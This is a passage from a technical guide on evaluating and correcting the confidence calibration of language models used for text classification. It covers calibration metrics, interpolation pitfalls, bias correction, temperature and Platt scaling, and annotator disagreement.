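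Published Brier scores are not always comparable. The version above uses only the probability of the chosen label. Another version sums the squared differences for every label and runs from 0 to 2. With two labels, it is twice the first. Ibrahim and Zaki report a median Brier score of 0.539 for Jev and 0.331 for GPT-5.6 Luna, even though Jev's ECE is less than half of Luna's. This is probably because Jev returned a probability for every label and Luna stated only one number, which would put the two scores on different scales. Both versions, like log loss in this form, treat a single reference label as correct, so testing a forecast of the annotator distribution requires a different comparison.

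### Ranking right labels above wrong ones

A researcher who wants to send doubtful labels to a person needs the wrong labels to have lower confidence than the correct ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. In the running example, 74 correct and 26 wrong labels form 1,924 pairs. The correct label has higher confidence in 945 pairs and the two tie in 624, so AUROC is (945 + 312)/1,924 = 0.65.

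With the constant confidence of 0.74, every pair ties, so AUROC is 0.5 even though calibration is perfect. Halving the original confidence values makes calibration much worse but leaves AUROC at 0.65.

A model can also have low calibration error when most of its labels are wrong. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026), 41 models sorted requests to a voice assistant into 60 intents, such as setting an alarm or playing music. Pythia-1.4B had the lowest ECE, 0.032, but it was right on only 3% of the requests, and its confidence was similarly low.

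An accuracy-rejection curve shows how accuracy changes as a researcher discards the least confident labels. In the running example, accuracy is 74% with nothing discarded. It rises to 79% after discarding the 20 labels at 0.55, and to 84% after discarding the 30 at 0.75 as well. The area under this curve (AUARC) summarises it in one number. Unlike AUROC, AUARC depends on overall accuracy, so a more accurate model can score higher without ranking its errors any better. A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against the share of labels kept. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) uses the area under that curve because good average calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking of errors.

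For planning human review, it can be more useful to know how many errors a given amount of checking will find. Checking the 20 least confident labels in the example finds 9 of the 26 errors, or 35%, while a random check of 20 would find about 20% of them. Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024) plotted the share of errors found against the share of labels checked for three social science tasks in *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*. When they labelled the stance of tweets, the least confident 20% of labels contained about half of the errors. That result used a score that adds up the confidence of several models that chose the same label, so it reflects agreement between models as well as confidence.

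Farr and colleagues also compared scores from single models. The difference between the log-probabilities of the two most probable labels gave an average area of 64 out of 100, compared with 58 for the raw probability of the top token. With two labels, this difference ranks texts in the same order as the renormalised confidence, so the result is a reason to renormalise before sorting.

### When confidence takes only a few values

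In the running example, no threshold rejects exactly 35 labels, because 30 of them share a confidence of 0.75. The accuracy-rejection curve has real points only at 0%, 20% and 50% rejected, and researchers have to choose how to draw the curve between them. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that this choice can reverse the ranking of methods.

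They tested Qwen3-32B on four datasets, which were SST-2 (872 texts from film reviews to label as positive or negative), SST-5 (2,210 such texts with five grades of sentiment), Yahoo! Answers (6,000 questions with ten topics), and a set of 8,604 pairs of Amazon searches and products with four grades of relevance. On SST-2, the model stated only eight confidence values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%), and it gave 95% for more than half of the texts. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the labels left an accuracy of 97.9%. The next threshold rejected 39.7%, so a researcher who needed 98% accuracy would have to discard another 16% of the data.

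Linear interpolation joins the points of the curve with straight lines, as if accuracy rose gradually between thresholds, while stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy constant until the next real threshold. By convention, accuracy is 100% when no labels remain. In the running example, linear interpolation therefore draws a line from 84% accuracy with half the labels rejected to 100% with all of them rejected, though no threshold produces any point in between. The area under the curve is 0.86 with straight lines and 0.80 with steps. The more labels share the highest confidence, the more this final line can inflate the area.

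Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods, using four samples per text for the two that involve sampling. The areas below are averages over the four datasets, with ranks in brackets:

| Method | Linear | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Counting sampled labels | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| One stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Two best guesses, each with a stated confidence | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
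| Average stated confidence over samples | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

Counting labels drops from first to last when the area is computed with steps, because four samples can produce only a few different shares. Its area is then only slightly above the 0.652 that random confidence values achieved. The token probability hardly ever repeats, so its area doesn't change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested without token probabilities, showed the same drop for counting. Several published evaluations use a standard software function that interpolates linearly, so their comparisons between stated, sampled and token-based confidence may favour the wrong method.

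Merdjanovska and colleagues also propose a way to get more distinct values from a stated confidence. When the model writes "95", it has assigned a probability to every digit that could have appeared in each position. Their method takes the expected value of the two digits:

$$\text{confidence (\%)} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units} = d)$$

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.75 and 0 with probability 0.25. The expected value is 88 + 3.75 = 91.75, instead of the stated 95. This is approximate because the units probabilities assume the tens digit that the model wrote. An exact calculation would need another pass through the model for each alternative tens digit.

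The number of distinct values rose from at most 12 to at least 630 on every dataset. On SST-2, reaching 98% accuracy required rejecting 28.1% of the labels, down from 39.7%. Averaged over the datasets, the stepwise area rose from 0.713 to 0.736, which matches the result of averaging four stated values but takes a quarter of the compute. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The method therefore allows finer thresholds and ranks labels somewhat better, but it doesn't correct overconfidence. It also requires token probabilities, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

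### The effect of post-training

Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant, using examples of good answers and feedback on the model's own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces the belief that post-training damages calibration to Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), among others. In that account, pretrained models had well-calibrated next-token probabilities, and post-training made their calibration markedly worse.

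Some recent tests on newer models also found worse calibration after post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pretrained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. ECE rose in all five pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.018 to 0.262, and the number of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 increased from 38 to 596. The chat format explained only part of the change. In a separate comparison of three pairs, post-trained models given the same bare prompts as the pretrained ones still made 4 to 14 times as many of these confident errors. *BaseCal* (2026) also reports overconfidence on factual questions after post-training.

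When Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers for each confident error, the post-trained models kept repeating the same false answer in 68% of cases. A measure of disagreement among sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.78 for pretrained models but only 0.51, close to chance, for post-trained ones. Estimating confidence by counting sampled labels could have the same problem, although choosing from a short list of labels differs from recalling a fact.

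The results for classification are mixed. Ganesh and colleagues tested 41 models, including eight pairs that could be compared before and after post-training on 500 requests. Post-training raised expected calibration error (ECE) in five pairs and lowered it in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.396 to 0.329 on intents, although it rose for the same model in the other study.

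Part of the conflict may come from how the two studies measured confidence. Huang and colleagues averaged the probability per token, whereas Ganesh and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a freely written answer. Multiplying lowers the confidence of longer labels, and the probability can be split among different ways of writing the same answer. The pretrained Llama model was right on 68.8% of the requests. Since confidence can't exceed 1, overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 0.312, so some of the model's ECE of 0.396 must come from underconfidence. Post-training may have reduced that underconfidence simply by making the model stick to the listed labels.

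Ganesh and colleagues warn that their confidence measure is approximate and sensitive to label length. They computed it on only one dataset, using models with at most 9 billion parameters. Their results are enough to reject a general rule that post-training harms calibration in classification, but they provide little evidence about the size of the effect in current commercial models.

### How current models do

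Recent tests of commercial models mostly rely on stated confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released up to 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time on average. They were most overconfident on difficult questions and often underconfident on easy ones, so a model that is well calibrated on an easy labelling task may not be on a hard one.

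Models that reason before answering did better. In one test, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. Life tables supplied the true probabilities. The average ECE was 0.037 for five reasoning models and 0.150 for six chat models. The two groups differ in more than reasoning, but GPT-5 also did worse when set to low reasoning effort. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), its Brier score on 200 multiple-choice questions was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% would score 0.1875, and 5 of the 15 models did worse than that.

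For text classification, the best recent evidence comes from the 19 language models that Ibrahim and Zaki tested. The figures below are medians over 15 social science tasks:

| Model | ECE | Share of labels at 0.9 or above | Accuracy of those labels | Area under the coverage–accuracy curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% | 0.783 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% | 0.796 |
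| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 10% | 94% | 0.766 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% | 0.795 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71% | 74% | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% | 0.759 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% | 0.708 |

The three Claude models seldom stated a confidence of 0.9 or more, and they were usually right when they did. GPT-5.6 Luna stated 0.9 or more for most texts and was wrong on about a third of those. The last column, which measures accuracy as the confidence threshold rises, ranks the models differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the largest area of the 19 models, even though its ECE is more than three times that of Opus 5. Its confidence is useful for deciding which labels to check first, but a label it gives 0.9 doesn't have a 90% chance of being right. The OpenAI and Gemini models ran with low reasoning effort, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

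Calibration can be much worse on other tasks. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight models rate texts from 0 to 100 on 14 constructs, such as politeness and formality. They counted a rating as correct if it was close enough to the human one, for example within 10 points. GPT-5-mini's ratings correlated most strongly with the human ratings (0.605), but its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.466.

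They also tested the effect of keeping only confident labels. GPT-5-nano rated about 4,000 sentences from the minutes of the US central bank's rate-setting committee by whether they favoured tighter or looser monetary policy. The researchers then estimated how strongly this stance was related to changes in consumer prices. The coefficient was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with all of the model's labels. Keeping only the labels with a confidence above 90% reduced it to 0.026, further from the human result. Miscalibration may not explain the whole drop, because the filter also removed sentences that the human estimate included.

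Calibration on one task is also a poor predictor of calibration on another. Jev's ECE was 0.538 on empathy in conversations but 0.063 on features of Indian English, where Ibrahim and Zaki had expected it to do badly. They recommend collecting a small set of reference labels for every construct before relying on a confidence threshold. If all labels with confidence above 0.9 will be accepted, most of the reference set should cover items the model labeled with confidence above 0.9. With 100 such items and an accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is about ±7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the failure on empathy but too large to distinguish 85% from 90%.

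## Correcting biased and overconfident probabilities

Reference labels can help to correct miscalibration as well as expose it. A model may favour one label regardless of the text, and this bias is worth checking for first because finding it takes no reference labels. A model biased towards "positive" gives that label too much probability on every text, while an overconfident model gives too much to whichever label it chooses, so the two faults need different corrections.

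### Why a model favours some label words

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) studied GPT-3 with prompts that contained a few labelled examples. The model tended to repeat the label most common among the examples, and the label nearest the end of the prompt had even more influence. When the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, the smallest version tested called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half were positive. With another prompt, swapping the order of two examples cut accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

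Models also favour some words before they see any examples. On a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose a label more often if the label's name was more frequent on the web (a correlation of 0.67). *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) lists later studies in which models favoured certain positions in a list of answer options.

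Surface-form competition also biases the probabilities, because a label with many everyday synonyms loses more probability to them than a label with few. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option, "whirlpool bath", loses so much probability to "bathtub", which is not one of the options, that a wrong option with a more common name can score higher.

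These results come from old models. The only way to know how strongly a current model is biased toward certain labels on a given prompt is to measure it, which takes a few extra calls.

### Dividing out the lean

Zhao and colleagues keep the prompt as it is and replace the text with an input that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string. A model without a lean should then divide its probability evenly. If it gives label *k* the probability $\hat{p}_k$ instead, the correction multiplies that label's probability on every real text by a weight $w_k$. The weights have to make the empty input come out even, so $w_k\hat{p}_k$ must be the same for all labels, and $w_k = 1/\hat{p}_k$ achieves this. After renormalising, the corrected probability is

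$$q_k = \frac{p_k/\hat{p}_k}{\sum_j p_j/\hat{p}_j}$$

Suppose a model assigns "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 on an empty input, and 0.6 and 0.4 on a real text. Dividing each probability for the text by the one for the empty input gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, which renormalise to 0.39 and 0.61, so the label changes to "negative". The text lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.7 to 0.6, so it counts as evidence for "negative". With two labels, the correction is the same as raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7.

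Zhao and colleagues call this *contextual calibration*. On a news-topic task with no examples in the prompt, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 43.9% to 73.9%. It made little difference where the model already did well. With eight examples in the prompt, accuracy on film reviews went from 95.6% to 95.3%. The choice of empty input also matters. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without the correction, 69.1% with "the" as the input and 79.4% with "the man." It is therefore safer to average over several inputs, as Zhao and colleagues did.

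Holtzman and colleagues use the same kind of division to compensate for rare label words. They compare the probability of a label after the full prompt with its probability after a short phrase that only sets up the kind of answer:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid \text{text})}{P(y \mid \text{short phrase})}$$

One correction selects the label with the highest pointwise mutual information with the text, which measures how much more likely the label becomes once the model has seen the text. Suppose "opinionated" has a probability of 0.02 after the text and 0.002 after the phrase "The sentence is", while "factual" has 0.05 and 0.02. "Factual" is more probable after the text, but the text makes "opinionated" ten times as likely and "factual" only 2.5 times, so the corrected label is "opinionated". On film reviews, this correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 63.6% to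 71.4%, compared with 75.8% for contextual calibration. On a set of easy school science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%, so it needs to be checked on labelled texts before use.

An "empty" input can carry meaning. When the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, putting "N/A" in both places creates a matching pair, which biases the model towards "yes". Zhou and colleagues found that contextual calibration lowered accuracy on such a task from 81.2% to 56.9% for the small version of Google's PaLM 2. Their alternative, *batch calibration*, estimates this bias from real, unlabelled texts by averaging each label's probability over a batch and using the averages as $\hat{p}_k$. About ten texts were enough. Over 13 tasks, the small PaLM 2 had an average accuracy of 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration.

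### Why removing the lean doesn't calibrate the model

The word "calibration" in these names is misleading. Zhao and colleagues compare their method to zeroing a scale and note that this differs from matching confidence to accuracy. Zhou and colleagues evaluate their method only by its accuracy.

The goals diverge partly because all three methods ignore how common the labels really are. By Bayes' rule, dividing *P*(label | text) by *P*(label) gives *P*(text | label) divided by *P*(text), which measures how strongly the text points to the label but leaves out the label's base rate. Suppose that 10% of the comments in a batch are hateful and the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, so that "hateful" averages 0.1. A comment with a probability of 0.15 then gets 0.15/0.1 = 1.5 for "hateful" and 0.85/0.9 = 0.94 for "not hateful", which renormalise to 0.61 and 0.39. Batch calibration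 has wrongly raised the probability from 15% to 61% by correcting for a real imbalance in the data as if the prompt had caused it. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a few labelled texts, if available, to choose how strongly to apply the correction.

Division also does little to reduce overconfidence. With the empty input from the earlier example, it lowers a probability of 0.99 for "positive" only to 0.98. Zhao and colleagues' general formula applies a softmax to the divided scores, which would give 0.80. Both versions choose the same label, so accuracy can't show which confidence is better.

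Dhar and colleagues tested a related method on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The method estimates the model's bias from the labelled examples in the prompt. It raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.257 to 0.278. Such a correction is a reasonable way to get better labels, but the corrected probabilities still have to be compared with reference labels.

### Temperature scaling

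The simplest correction for overconfidence raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and renormalises:

$$q_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature *T* above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. For a binary prediction with a confidence of 0.95, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 0.81. The square roots of 0.95 and 0.05 are 0.975 and 0.224, and dividing 0.975 by their sum gives 0.81. The odds fall from 19 to 1 to √19 to 1, or about 4.4 to 1. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that applying this calculation to probabilities gives the same result as dividing the model's logits by *T*, so it also works where an interface returns only log-probabilities.

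To find *T*, the researcher tries different values on texts with reference labels and keeps the one with the lowest log loss. In the previous section's example of 100 sentences, labels with confidences of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 were right 84%, 70% and 55% of the time. The best temperature is about 1.7, which changes the confidences to 0.85, 0.66 and 0.53. ECE falls from 0.07 to 0.02, measured on the same labels used to choose the temperature. The most confident group's confidence now nearly matches its accuracy, but the other two groups are slightly underconfident because a single temperature cannot fit all three. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, describes this limitation as the trade-off for a method that resists overfitting.

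With two labels, scaling by a single temperature preserves the order of the odds and keeps them on the same side of 1. Every text therefore keeps its label and its place in the confidence ranking, so accuracy, AUROC and the accuracy-rejection curve stay the same. Temperature scaling can help a researcher set the threshold for human review, but it doesn't improve the ranking used to choose which texts to review.

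With three or more labels, temperature scaling still can't change the chosen label, but it can change how items rank by confidence. For example, the soft label (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) has higher confidence than (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), but a temperature of 2 reverses their order by lowering their confidences to 0.44 and 0.47. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence more when the remaining probability is spread over several alternatives.

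Mattei and Loureiro also warn that changing the temperature can shift the overall proportions of the labels, which matters when soft labels are added up to estimate how common a category is. If 1,000 comments each have a probability of 0.05 of being hateful, the estimate is 50 hateful comments. At a temperature of 2, each probability becomes 0.19 and the estimate rises to 187. If the model was overconfident that these comments were harmless, the new estimate may be better. If it was overconfident only about other comments, the temperature corrects those probabilities but makes these too high.

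Fitting a temperature can also fail when the calibration set is small. If the model got every text in the set right, log loss keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, and the best fit is a confidence of 1 for everything. A model with 90% accuracy will make no mistakes on 10 texts 35% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never increase confidence. Stated confidences of 100% also have to be changed to something like 99.5% before fitting, because no temperature changes a probability of exactly 1.

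### Platt, isotonic and Dirichlet scaling

Platt scaling, for two labels, fits two numbers *a* and *b*:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{b}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a}$$

Here *p* is the probability of one fixed label, such as "positive", whether or not the model chose it. The exponent *a* acts as an inverse temperature, 1/*T*, and the factor $e^b$ corrects a bias towards one label. Setting *a* = 1 and $e^b$ = 0.3/0.7 reproduces the contextual calibration example. Platt scaling learns *a* and *b* from reference labels, so it can correct bias and overconfidence together without assuming that the labels are equally common. It can change the model's answers, which is necessary for removing bias.

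Isotonic regression fits a series of steps instead of a formula. It assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, and it finds the rising steps with the smallest squared error. In the example of 100 sentences, accuracy already rises with confidence, so isotonic regression replaces the confidences 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 with the accuracies of their groups, 0.84, 0.70 and 0.55. If only 15 of the 30 labels at 0.75 had been right, their accuracy would have been 50%, below the 55% of the group at 0.55. The method would then have merged the two groups and given all 50 labels a confidence of 26/50 = 0.52. Merging creates ties, which leave fewer thresholds to choose from.

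For more than two labels, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, introduced Dirichlet calibration. It computes each label's new score as a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of all the labels, plus a constant, and applies a softmax:

$$\mathbf{q} = \text{softmax}(W \log \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{b})$$

The name comes from the Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for sets of probabilities that add up to one. The weights in *W* can capture confusions between particular labels. For example, if a model tends to call mixed sentences "subjective", the correction can move probability from "subjective" to "mixed" without changing the probability of "objective". Matrix scaling is the same method applied to logits.

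Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only correction of this linear form that never changes the chosen label. A researcher who wants to keep the hard labels fixed, perhaps because they are already published, can use it safely. Someone who suspects that the model overuses a label needs one of the more flexible methods.

### How many reference labels a correction needs

Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan (2024), in *Label with Confidence*, tested small calibration sets on 12 yes/no product labelling tasks with a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. They compared temperature scaling with vector scaling, which gives each label its own weight and constant and is close to Platt scaling when there are two labels. Without correction, the average calibration error was 0.070. With randomly chosen reference labels, it was:

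| Reference labels | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.123 |
| 20 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
| 50 | 0.067 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.042 |

Using ten labels made calibration worse, and using 20 made little difference. With 50 or more, the more flexible method was clearly better, which suggests that the model was biased towards "yes" or "no" on some tasks. Labels from similar tasks were not an adequate replacement, and the lowest error they gave was 0.068.

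Hovsepian and colleagues also chose texts by the model's confidence, taking more from the confidence ranges that seemed to need the most correction. With 100 labels, this reduced the error of vector scaling from 0.042 to 0.038. Selecting by confidence is legitimate because it doesn't change how often labels at a given confidence are right. Selecting by the reference label does change that rate, so a calibration set with extra hateful comments will make the model's "hateful" labels look more accurate than they are in the full data.

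Methods with many parameters need far more data. Matrix and Dirichlet scaling fit *K*² + *K* parameters for *K* labels, or 12 for three labels and 3,660 for 60. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) tested matrix scaling on classifiers that predate large language models. With five labels and 1,101 calibration texts, about 37 per parameter, ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.024. With 20 labels and 2,259 texts, about five per parameter, ECE rose from 0.080 to 0.091. On one image classifier with 100 labels, matrix scaling raised ECE from 0.165 to 0.255, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.013. Mattei and Loureiro report that penalizing large weights makes the flexible methods more competitive.

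The following figures are rough guides based on these results. The one for isotonic regression assumes ten steps of 100 labels each.

| Method | Numbers to fit | Reference labels | Can it change the chosen label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | 50–100 | No |
| Platt (two labels) | 2 | 50–100 | Yes |
| Isotonic | One per step | About 1,000 | Only if applied to each label's probability |
| Dirichlet | *K*² + *K* | About 500 for three labels, thousands for ten | Yes |

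The labels used to fit any correction method can't also be used to test whether it worked. With 100 labels, a researcher can fit on 80 and test on the other 20, doing this five times with a different 20 each time so that every label is used for testing once.

### Using the examples in the prompt

Many labelling prompts already contain examples with reference labels. Dhar and colleagues (October 2026) use these as a small calibration set. As the language model reads through the prompt, it can predict the label of each example from the ones before it, and comparing these predictions with the given labels shows how far to trust its confidence in this particular prompt. Their program, CalibFormer, is a small neural network with 0.61 million parameters that learns to make this judgement. It receives five numbers for each example and for the new text:

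- the probability of the model's top label
- the probability of its second choice
- whether its previous prediction was right
- the probability it gave to the correct label of the previous example
- the squared difference between that probability and 1

CalibFormer estimates the probability that the model's label for the new text is right. Dhar and colleagues then get a full soft label by finding the temperature that gives the chosen label this probability. With two labels, no temperature can lower the chosen label's probability below 0.5, so an estimate of 0.4 can only be used as a warning that the label is probably wrong.

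CalibFormer was trained once, on the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b for ten classification tasks such as sentiment, topic and toxicity. It was then tested on four other models, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using eight new datasets. These covered software tool use, toxic text, requests to a voice assistant, medical exam questions, common-sense questions and counterfactual statements in product reviews. Gemini was tested on four of the eight.

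CalibFormer, a neural network, reduced average ECE from 0.183 to 0.061 on Phi-4-mini when the prompt contained examples similar to the text, and from 0.122 to 0.045 on Gemini 2.5 Flash with random examples. Fitting an ordinary temperature to the same examples achieved most of this improvement without a neural network. It lowered ECE to 0.084 on Phi-4-mini and to between 0.067 and 0.082 on Gemini, depending on how the researchers obtained the predictions. A version of CalibFormer that received only confidence and correctness as input did nearly as well as the full one.

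Hovsepian and colleagues found that correction with ten labels made calibration worse. Much of the difference from the results above is explained by how well calibrated the models were to begin with. Fitting a temperature to a handful of labels often leaves an ECE of 0.07 to 0.10, which is much better than 0.183 but worse than 0.043. Qwen3.5-9B started with an ECE of 0.043 on the product reviews, and both temperature scaling (0.073) and CalibFormer (0.063) increased it. Researchers should therefore measure calibration before deciding whether to correct it.

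CalibFormer needs label probabilities for every example as well as for the text. Few recent commercial models return these, but in a test on Phi-4-mini, CalibFormer also worked with probabilities estimated from 20 sampled answers, though this took much more computation.

### Training a model to state its confidence

If a researcher can change the model's parameters, calibration can become part of its training. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tune a model to write a better confidence after its answer. When the model is about to write the number, it has a probability $q_i$ for each value from 0 to 100. The training loss is the Brier score that the model can expect if it picks a number from these probabilities:

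$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

As before, *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model puts a probability of 0.7 on "90" and 0.3 on "50". The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64 if the answer is wrong and 0.08 if it is right. Over many questions, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. The training data only need to record whether each answer was correct, so nobody has to decide the right confidence for it.

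Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, and tested them on it and four other question sets. For Llama-3.1-8B, average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108. Much of that improvement came from HotpotQA, where ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041. On StrategyQA, another reasoning test, it fell only from 0.147 to 0.139. Qwen2.5-7B improved less, from an average of 0.378 to 0.287. The method improved calibration beyond its training data, but unevenly, and Li and colleagues did not test it on labelling tasks. For a single codebook, fitting Platt scaling to 100 reference labels is much less work.

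### What recalibration cannot correct

All methods that adjust confidence after the fact depend on the model giving different confidence to right and wrong labels. *Calibrate to Discriminate* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 models often failed to do this. On average over five classification tasks, high-confidence labels were about as accurate as low-confidence ones. The best correction would then give every label the same confidence, which doesn't help find errors.

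A better ranking requires new information from the model. Cheng and colleagues asked the model to label each text together with other unlabelled texts. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the F1 score from 0.52 to 0.70, and averaging over several sets of companion texts raised it to 0.74. It also widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong labels.

Recalibration also treats the reference labels as correct. In the earlier example of news sentences with quoted opinions, it would leave the confidence at 0.7 under one rule for quotations and lower it to 0.5 under the other. Each value estimates how often the model's labels match the reference labels made under that rule, and neither helps to decide which rule to adopt. Where annotators disagree, fitting to the majority label can move confidence further from the distribution of the annotators' labels.

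Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models in the Loop* that a single prompt often fails to capture everything a task requires. For instance, a comment that links to a music video is more likely to be spam on a news site than on a video site. Suppose a researcher asks a model only whether a comment is spam, and the model answers "spam" with a confidence of 0.9 for every comment with such a link. If half of these comments come from each site, and only those on the news site have the reference label "spam", isotonic regression will lower the confidence to 0.5. With more reference labels, the researcher could estimate this 0.5 more precisely but still couldn't separate the two kinds of comment. To separate them, the researcher has to add the rule about sites to the task definition and tell the model where each comment appeared.

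## Calibration when people disagree about the right label

More information in the prompt can settle some cases, but annotators disagree about other texts even when they have all the relevant information. Researchers usually score a model against the label that most annotators chose and discard the disagreement. A model can then have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't reflect that disagreement.

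### Why a perfect forecast looks underconfident

Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 between "offensive" and "not offensive" on each of 100 comments. A model that predicts this split exactly gives "offensive" a probability of 0.7 every time. The majority label is "offensive" for all 100 comments, so the model is always right with a confidence of only 0.7, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30. To reduce the error to zero, it would need a confidence of 1, which would no longer show that 30% of annotators disagree.

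In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan and colleagues make this a general objection. A forecaster that outputs the exact annotator distribution for every text always picks the voted label, so its accuracy is 100%. Its confidence is below 100% wherever annotators disagree, and ECE counts the difference as calibration error. They conclude that ECE does not apply to such data, because its definition assumes that each prediction is either right or wrong.

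Their test used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each of 4,645 items. For most items, annotators read two sentences and judged whether the first makes the second definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Given "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom", 35 people said "The woman is sewing" was correct, 34 said incorrect and 31 said neither. The dataset's creators had picked items on which at most three of five earlier annotators agreed. Even so, all 100 new annotators gave the same answer on some items, so five votes can be a poor guide to how much people disagree.

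On one part of ChaosNLI, the perfect forecaster had an ECE of 0.25, which means the voted label received 75% of the votes on average. RoBERTa, a small language model trained for this task, had a better ECE of 0.14, although it matched the voted label on only 74% of the items.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the soft label with the annotator distribution on each item instead. Their strictest measure is half the sum of the absolute differences:

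$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - \pi_k|$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's probability for label *k* and $\pi_k$ is the share of annotators who chose it. The distance is always zero for the perfect forecaster. A model that gave "correct" 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each would be 0.55 away from the votes on the woman at the loom.

Temperature scaling also looks less effective by this measure. Scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the annotators fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model made fewer large errors, but it also matched the annotators almost exactly on fewer items. A single temperature lowers confidence on items that everyone agrees about as well as on disputed ones.

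### Scoring against a randomly chosen annotator

Researchers can still use ECE if they change how they choose the reference label. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) draw each item's reference label at random from its annotator distribution, compute ECE, and average it over 100 draws. In the 100-comment example, each draw gives about 70 "offensive" labels, so a confidence of 0.7 is correct. The average ECE estimates how overconfident the model would seem to a user who checked each prediction against one person's label.

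This removes the penalty for a perfect forecast, but a model can still lower its ECE by giving every text the same confidence. Tao and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score and log loss against the annotator distribution, which penalise this.

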